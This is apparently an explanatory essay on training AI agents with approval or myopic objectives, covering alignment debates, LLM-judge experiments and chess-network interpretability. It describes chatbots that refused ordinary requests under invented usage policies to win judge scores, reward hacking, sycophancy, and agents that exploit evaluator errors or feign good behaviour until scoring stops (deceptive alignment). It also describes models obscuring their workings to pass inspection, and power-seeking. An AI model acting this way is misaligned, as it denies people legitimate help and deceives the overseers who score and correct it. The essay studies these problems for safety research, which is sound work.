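In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that this shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. To correct this, they propose subtracting a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above the base model's level. Developers can only do this for a flaw they have already identified.

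Replacing human raters with models brings other weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true standard of quality. They trained smaller judge models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then trained chatbots on the judges' scores. Some judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned first.

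Chatbots trained with the direct judges scored higher and higher with those judges but eventually scored lower with the large model. Chatbots trained with the reasoning judges scored very well with the large model too, but they did so by learning a routine rather than by writing better. A chatbot would refuse the request for breaking a usage policy it had invented to fit that request, then add its own assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

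The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. One of these chatbots, based on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, beat the baseline model about 90% of the time on the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares models' answers. It ranked above much stronger models such as o4-mini. In preliminary runs, Liu and colleagues had seen replies designed to win high scores, and they had even added a rule against such replies to the judges' instructions.

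This is strong evidence that a weak model can find errors in a much stronger judge, since each reply is a single action with one score and there are no later steps to exploit. It also shows that a judge's accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor predictor of the chatbot it will produce. After training, the direct and reasoning judges agreed with the large model to a similar degree on a fixed set of test replies, yet they produced very different chatbots. The reasoning judges were useful only if they had learned from the large model's reasoning, and they may have copied its errors along with its standards.

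A model can drift in this way without any training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes work in which one model repeatedly revised its output in response to another model's evaluation. The evaluation score could keep rising while the true quality fell.

### The dispute over small errors

Reward functions contain errors too, so the case for approval depends on which errors do more damage. Rohin Shah's main argument in the 2020 exchange with Ngo was that a small error in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. Most simple rewards are easier to collect with more resources and power, so an agent that maximises them has reason to seek both. An agent trained on approval has reason to seek them only if the overseer approves of the steps involved.

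Shah's example was a racing boat that went round in circles because of an error in its automatic reward. Shah conceded that a person giving rewards would have stopped the boat, as would a person giving approval, and argued instead that people are better at giving approval than at giving rewards.

Ngo answered with the example of an agent that collects berries. If its reward is the number of berries, it has reason to gain power to get more. If an overseer instead approves of actions insofar as they should lead to more berries, and predicts correctly, the overseer will strongly approve of gaining power and the agent will learn the same behaviour. An approval function that ignored consequences might be safe, but it would not train an agent to do anything difficult. Ngo sees no virtue in most approval functions being safe if none of the safe ones describe what people want from AI.

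Shah replied that an overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo pointed out that a reward can also penalise unauthorised attempts to gain power, if overseers are equally able to notice them. He conceded that myopic training forces overseers to keep watching, but thought they could watch just as carefully under ordinary RL.

Shah and Ngo agreed that the main question was whether people can judge actions without estimating how good the consequences will be. Shah thought that people mostly do, by following habits and rules of thumb. For example, most people don't add up the results before rejecting the idea of killing one person to give organs to five others. An overseer who judges this way can reject a power grab because of the kind of action it is, however large the payoff. Ngo doubted that such judgements would suffice for agents that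 devise new strategies, because people have no rules of thumb for actions they haven't thought of.

They also disagreed about what makes an error small. Ngo argued that the relevant error is in the process that produces the scores, since one false belief can inflate the scores of a series of actions. By the earlier bounds, with a discount factor of 0.99, a belief that misleads the overseer at every step can cause a hundred times as much loss as one misjudged choice. Abram Demski, another researcher in the discussion, similarly thought that independent errors in separate answers would be tolerable, but not a wrong conclusion about human values that influenced many later answers.

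The Unlock Door results partly support Shah. Both kinds of agent could corrupt their scores by moving the same blocks, but ordinary RL reduced the return to 1.0, while the approval agent trained with a policy gradient still reached 13.4. However, the simulated overseer never mistook tampering for progress. Ngo's objection concerns an overseer who forecasts good results without realising they will be false. Such an overseer would also approve of walking towards the blocks. The chatbot results only partly fit either position. A single persistent error corrupted the whole policy because it applied to almost any request, but the policy learned to refuse uselessly rather than to seek power.

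### Agents that aim at the evaluation

In 2022 Turner, who had sided with Shah in that exchange, argued against agents whose own aim is to find plans that an evaluator will rate highly. Christiano's original approval-directed agent is one of these, because it looks for the action with the highest predicted rating.

Turner imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. At first both versions of the boy behave well. But suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without noticing, rates plans a little higher if they involve him. The boy who cares about her evaluations starts to spend time near the gym teacher. As he grows more intelligent, he finds larger flaws in her judgement, until he discovers a meaningless pattern of scribbles that she would rate at ten million.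 The boy who cares about hard work might also make mistakes, but he has no reason to search for them.

Exploiting the overseer's errors is a case of the optimizer's curse in which an intelligent agent does the searching. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent. The danger depends on how many actions the agent can choose from. Turner expected few problems if the set of possible actions is small, but serious ones if an action can be three paragraphs of English.

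Shah agreed that such an agent would exploit its evaluator's errors, but he did not accept that the alternative avoids the problem. Someone still has to teach the value of hard work, and the attempt may produce a boy who values difficulty instead, so that he takes harder and harder courses and his grades keep falling. An agent meant to make diamonds might learn to make pictures of diamonds because its trainers once rewarded a picture by mistake. Turner replied that values can be imperfect without disaster, because an agent uses its values to choose plans and does not search for plans that exploit errors in them. Shah answered that an agent with slightly wrong values will pursue them just as hard as it would pursue the right ones.

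Shah also thought that an evaluator only needs to be good enough that the agent cannot exploit its remaining errors. The evaluator could examine the plan, the reasoning behind it, and even the agent's entire training history. Another reader suggested that Turner was really criticizing simple evaluators that are never updated and face an enormous range of possible plans.

Turner's argument does not apply directly to training on approval. Training scores shape what an agent does, but the agent need not end up seeking high scores. Turner explicitly excluded such training from the criticism. Shah expected most near-future AI systems to have aims of their own even if developers trained them with amplification or debate, and Turner agreed that these methods would produce such agents.

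## Whether the trained agent plans ahead anyway

If Turner and Shah are right that an agent trained on approval can end up with aims of its own, its training method does not determine how it reasons. Setting γ to 0 means that no action gets credit for later rewards during training, but the agent may still think many steps ahead when it chooses an action.

### Myopic training and myopic reasoning

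Myopic training and myopic reasoning are easy to mix up. Partway through the 2020 exchange with Ngo, Turner realised that Ngo had been discussing myopic training, while Turner had meant myopic reasoning. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) calls a model myopic if it chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what a certain overseer would say, and non-myopic if it chooses its output for its consequences. Ngo complained that nobody had specified myopic thinking very well, and Hubinger's definition is still loose, since a fixed standard can itself refer to consequences.

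Ngo compares two agents. Developers train the first with ordinary RL on some reward, and the second with γ = 0 on approval equal to the optimal Q-function of the same reward. The first agent does well if it can tell which actions lead to high reward later, so planning helps it. Planning helps the second agent for the same reason, because it does well if it can tell which actions have high Q-values, and a Q-value is the reward that an action can be expected to lead to. For example, a rat that enters an unfamiliar maze and gets a score of 4 or 3 for its first turn still has to work out what lies behind each junction.

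Real approval never equals the optimal Q-function, but the argument holds as long as approval tracks consequences well enough to be useful. It shows that both kinds of training favour planning, but not that either is certain to produce it.

Rohin Shah defended myopic training against Ngo on other grounds, but he accepted this point and did not count short-sighted reasoning among the method's main benefits. According to Shah, Demski also agreed that myopic training is unlikely to produce myopic reasoning, though such reasoning would be good to have.

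Farquhar and colleagues also expect that agents trained with MONA can act on long horizons, much as language models trained to predict the next word write coherent paragraphs. Such an agent may even understand strategies that its overseer does not. They argue only that training gives it no incentive to use them, and that using them would probably lower its score. In places they go further and write that, because the agent does not "care" about later rewards, it will not choose an undetectable hack. Their theorem supports only the narrower claim that the training objective omits later rewards. What the agent cares about depends on which of the many high-scoring policies training happens to find.

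### Three ways to earn approval

The assistant in the earlier example has learned to write the full checklist, which the overseer scores at 0.9, instead of the thin one, which gets 0.45. It could be doing this out of habit, writing long, specific checklists because they scored well, without estimating what they lead to. It could contain a model of the overseer and write whatever it predicts the overseer will like. Christiano's original agent and TAMER work this way by design, but training could also produce such a model inside an ordinary policy. Or the assistant could do its own search for the checklist that leads to the best report.

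All of these earn 0.9 here, so training can favour one over another only if they perform differently on other tasks. Habits do well if tasks resemble each other and the agent has little computation for each step. Modelling the overseer helps if the same overseer scores many kinds of work and has persistent quirks. For example, if the overseer marks down any checklist laid out as a table, for no good reason, an agent that models the overseer will avoid tables everywhere, while one that searches for good reports will keep using them and lose points. The agent's own search does best on unfamiliar tasks, if the overseer judges them well.

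Developers need accurate approval scores to get a competent agent, but accuracy removes most of the pressure against independent planning. If every score is within ε of the optimal Q-value, the highest-scoring action can outscore the truly best one by at most 2ε. An agent that always finds the best action therefore loses at most 2ε of approval at each step. The more accurate the overseer, the less training can distinguish an agent that predicts the overseer's approval from one that plans for itself how to reach the outcomes the overseer wants, and with perfect scores it cannot distinguish them at all.

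Training may also fail to distinguish a search for good reports from a search for high grades. Until the assistant discovers padding, both lead it to write the full checklist. Once it does, a search for high grades assigns the thin checklist a value of 2.7, so the assistant writes it and gets 0.45, and training discourages that kind of search. But an assistant that knew the overseer was scoring it could wait, writing full checklists and getting 0.9 each time. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. It is Hubinger's main reason for wanting myopic reasoning, because an agent that doesn't care about later consequences has no reason to wait.

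Suppose that the developers now stop scoring. In the next few reports, the assistant comes across a new trick that would fool the grader:

| How the assistant chooses | Checklist it writes | What it does with the new trick |
|---|---|---|
| Habits | Full | Probably overlooks it |
| A model of the overseer's judgement | Full | Rejects it, if the model predicts disapproval |
| A search for good reports | Full | Ignores it, because the report would be no better |
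| A search for high grades | Thin, if it knows about padding | Uses it |

An agent that acts from habit is most predictable on familiar work and least reliable on new work. An agent with a model of the overseer will tend to pick actions the model overrates if it compares many actions by predicted score, and without new scores nothing corrects the model. It also matters whether the agent predicts the overseer's judgement or the score it is about to receive, because the two were the same throughout training but only the judgement still exists once scoring stops.

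### Chess networks trained one move at a time

Researchers can use chess to check whether single-step training can produce foresight, because they know what planning in chess would consist of. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (February 2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took 10 million human games from the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations, spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion scores. The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict a move's score from the position. To play, the network picks the legal move with the highest predicted score.

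Stockfish corresponds to the overseer, and its estimates correspond to foresight approval. No move gets credit for how the game went afterwards, and the program does not search when it plays.

The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles that each required a full sequence of correct moves. Memorization cannot explain this, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data. Far-sighted scores can evidently train far-sighted play even when no credit is passed back from later moves to earlier ones. The network was still weaker than its overseer, Stockfish. Against other programs it was rated 2299, while Stockfish, under the same time limit, was rated 2713.

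One of the network's weaknesses comes directly from Stockfish's scores. When several moves all force a win, Stockfish estimates a 100% chance of winning for each, so the network learned no preference among them and chooses more or less arbitrarily. A smaller version once passed up a checkmate in three moves for one in five. Because the network has no record of its earlier moves, it can switch between winning plans until it draws or even loses. A discount factor below 1 would have made the quicker win worth more.

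Ruoss and colleagues did not examine what happens inside the network. When they kept the number of parameters roughly constant, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers and 81.3% with 16, which would fit a network that calculates step by step through its layers. But four layers did worse than two, so this is weak evidence of look-ahead.

In June 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues published better evidence in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied the network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the search that normally accompanies it. The network's training target for each position came from searches by an earlier version of Leela, so it learned to reproduce the move choices of a program that looks ahead. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not, and looked for traces of the "third move", the player's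 own next move after the opponent's reply.

They found them in three experiments:

- They overwrote the network's internal data for one square with data from a slightly altered position. Doing this to the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's own destination, the most influential other square averaged only 0.55.
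- They set to zero a single number, out of about 1.5 million attention weights, that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles this lowered the log-odds by over 1.5.
- They trained a simple classifier to read the third move from the network's internal data. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

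This is strong evidence that a network can learn to look ahead from targets that concern one move at a time. The evidence comes from difficult puzzles that the network solved, so it does not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Some of the look-ahead may also have come from training a second output, which predicts the result of the game and shares most of the network with the output that proposes moves. Predicting the result does not reinforce any move, but it does give the network a target that lies in the future.

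Later studies found deeper and broader look-ahead. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced it to the fifth move and, faintly, to the seventh, though the results varied greatly with the type of position. In a set of 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play, disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network switch to the other. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Leela network processes different candidate moves in parallel through largely separate pathways.

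A network can also look ahead without acting on what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela's network would have chosen at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output did not. The same three kinds of experiment indicated that the look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved sacrificing a piece, and in 68% of cases the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers shifted its internal activity away from guarding against the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

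Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrides the calculation. When they ran the search that produces the training target, an average of 93% of its weight fell on the correct move, so the target was not the cause. Such positions had probably never come up in training, so a habit that works well in ordinary games carried over to them. Lin and colleagues describe a similar case, though in only one position. The newer network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a less decisive capture 35.8%, apparently because it overrated a defensive consideration.

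One agent can therefore have both habits and search, and training on single moves does not determine which it will use in unusual situations. The mixture may also differ between domains. Sandmann and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found language models doing arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb and no general method. They also cite studies from 2025 and 2026 that found planning in networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but at least one of those studies examined ordinary RL, so it provides little evidence about myopic training.

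### What chess cannot show about goals

Finding look-ahead in a network does not show what goal the network has, or whether it has one, because look-ahead is a way of computing a good move. Chess is a poor test of this because the overseer, Stockfish, and the task agree almost everywhere. Stockfish's score estimates the chance of winning, so a network that predicts Stockfish and one that pursues victory play nearly the same moves. No move can manipulate Stockfish or hide anything from it. The networks also start afresh with each position and keep no plan from one move to the next, though an agent that keeps notes or remembers its earlier reasoning could.

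Jenner and colleagues add that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, but suggest that such networks could still serve as test beds for the risks of learned optimisation. An informative test would be to give the engine a consistent error, such as overrating knights, and check whether a network trained on its scores looks ahead to winning positions or to positions the engine would overrate.

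### Imitating an overseer instead

Hubinger cares more about myopic reasoning than about myopic training, and considers imitation more promising than approval for producing myopic reasoning. In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, developers train the model to imitate those answers, and the cycle repeats. In the limit, the model answers like a huge tree of people consulting one another. In the approval-based version, the assisted person scores the model's answers. The resulting tree contains models as well as people, and each model tries to win the approval of the part of the tree below it. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that such a tree is safe, because the training directly rewards a model for fooling the person.

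The difference is visible in the updates. If aᴴ is what the overseer would do, then

imitation: Δθ = α · ∇ln π(aᴴ|s)

approval: Δθ = α · M(s,a) · ∇ln π(a|s)

The agent's own action a does not appear in the first line, so the agent cannot gain by impressing the overseer. In the second line, an action that fools the overseer raises M and so becomes more likely.

Approval can also amount to imitation. Suppose that the overseer settles on an answer before seeing the agent's, then gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The average approval update, leaving out α, is

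Σₐ π(a|s) M(s,a) ∇ln π(a|s) = π(aᴴ|s) ∇ln π(aᴴ|s)

This update points in the same direction as the imitation update and differs only in being smaller while the agent rarely gives that answer. Hubinger therefore notes that approval based on the distance from what the person would have done beforehand could lead back to the tree of people.

The drawback of imitation is that it provides less information. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks to copy only Stockfish's best move, and these solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for networks trained on scores. Scoring every legal move yields about 30 times as many examples as naming the best one, and a comparison with equal amounts of data largely confirmed that this difference caused the gap. Hubinger likewise expects human approval to be a richer signal than imitation, because judging an answer is generally easier than producing one.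 Approval may also teach a model ideas that no person would have had, or ideas that merely sound convincing.

Demski doubted that imitation is myopic in a useful sense. He argued that training a model to imitate a Q-learning agent one step at a time is not significantly different from Q-learning, so calling it myopic tells us little about safety. He cared more about whether small errors stay small. Hubinger replied that two models can differ internally even if their training is equivalent. For example, an imitator copies the odd habits of the agent it imitates, while a model that pursues the reward directly drops them. In imitative amplification, a model that optimized for long-run accuracy might give simpler and less useful answers to make the person consulting it easier to predict, which a myopic imitator would have no incentive to do.

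Ngo objected that nothing in the training selects for the myopic imitator. An agent trained to imitate an overseer who is pursuing some goal could do this well by copying the overseer's reasoning about that goal, and it might end up simply pursuing the goal. Shah similarly thought that the protection Hubinger described came from myopic reasoning and not from the training. The chess results partly support them. Leela's network was trained to imitate a search, which is closer to imitation than to approval, and it learned to look ahead. But Hubinger's claim is about what the look-ahead is for, which the experiments did not test.

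In addition to imitation, Hubinger proposes that the overseer inspect the model's internal workings to check that it is myopic, which might be easier than searching for deception directly. The overseer could do this at intervals or make the result part of the training signal. The second option could prevent deception from starting, but it could also teach the model to pass by obscuring its workings. Hubinger thinks approval training may worsen this problem because it rewards the model for deceiving the same person who inspects it.

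Ngo suggested a related use for approval, in which the overseer treats the agent's thoughts as part of its action and can therefore penalise a manipulative plan without predicting where it would lead. He still expected information about later events to help, and he did not think that discouraging bad thoughts would be enough to make an agent competent.

### Goals from elsewhere in training

Approval training is rarely the only training an agent receives. Before anyone scores its actions as an agent, a language model has learned to predict text, and developers have usually trained it to behave in certain ways. It may keep goals it learned in those stages.

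Approval training removes the effects of such a goal only where they lower the score. Suppose the assistant already has the goal of getting high grades, and it can add a harmless-looking line to the full checklist that will later let padding through. If the overseer gives 0.9 with or without the line, training favours neither version, so the assistant's existing tendency to add it survives. If the overseer scored the altered checklist at 0.8, training would gradually make it less common. MONA removed a hack in this way in the camera experiment, even though the starting policy already used it. But the approval scores there were exact and ranked the moves that set up the hack below the alternatives.

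Ngo suspected that goals become hard to change fairly early. He argued that an agent clever enough to understand how it was trained will already have most of its goals, just as most people did not change their aims when they learned about evolution. He called this argument very speculative. If it is right, developers have to prevent harmful intentions from arising, and he did not expect myopic training to help much with that.

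Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA may still engage in multi-step reward hacking, because MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. They write that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model may pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never directly encouraged.
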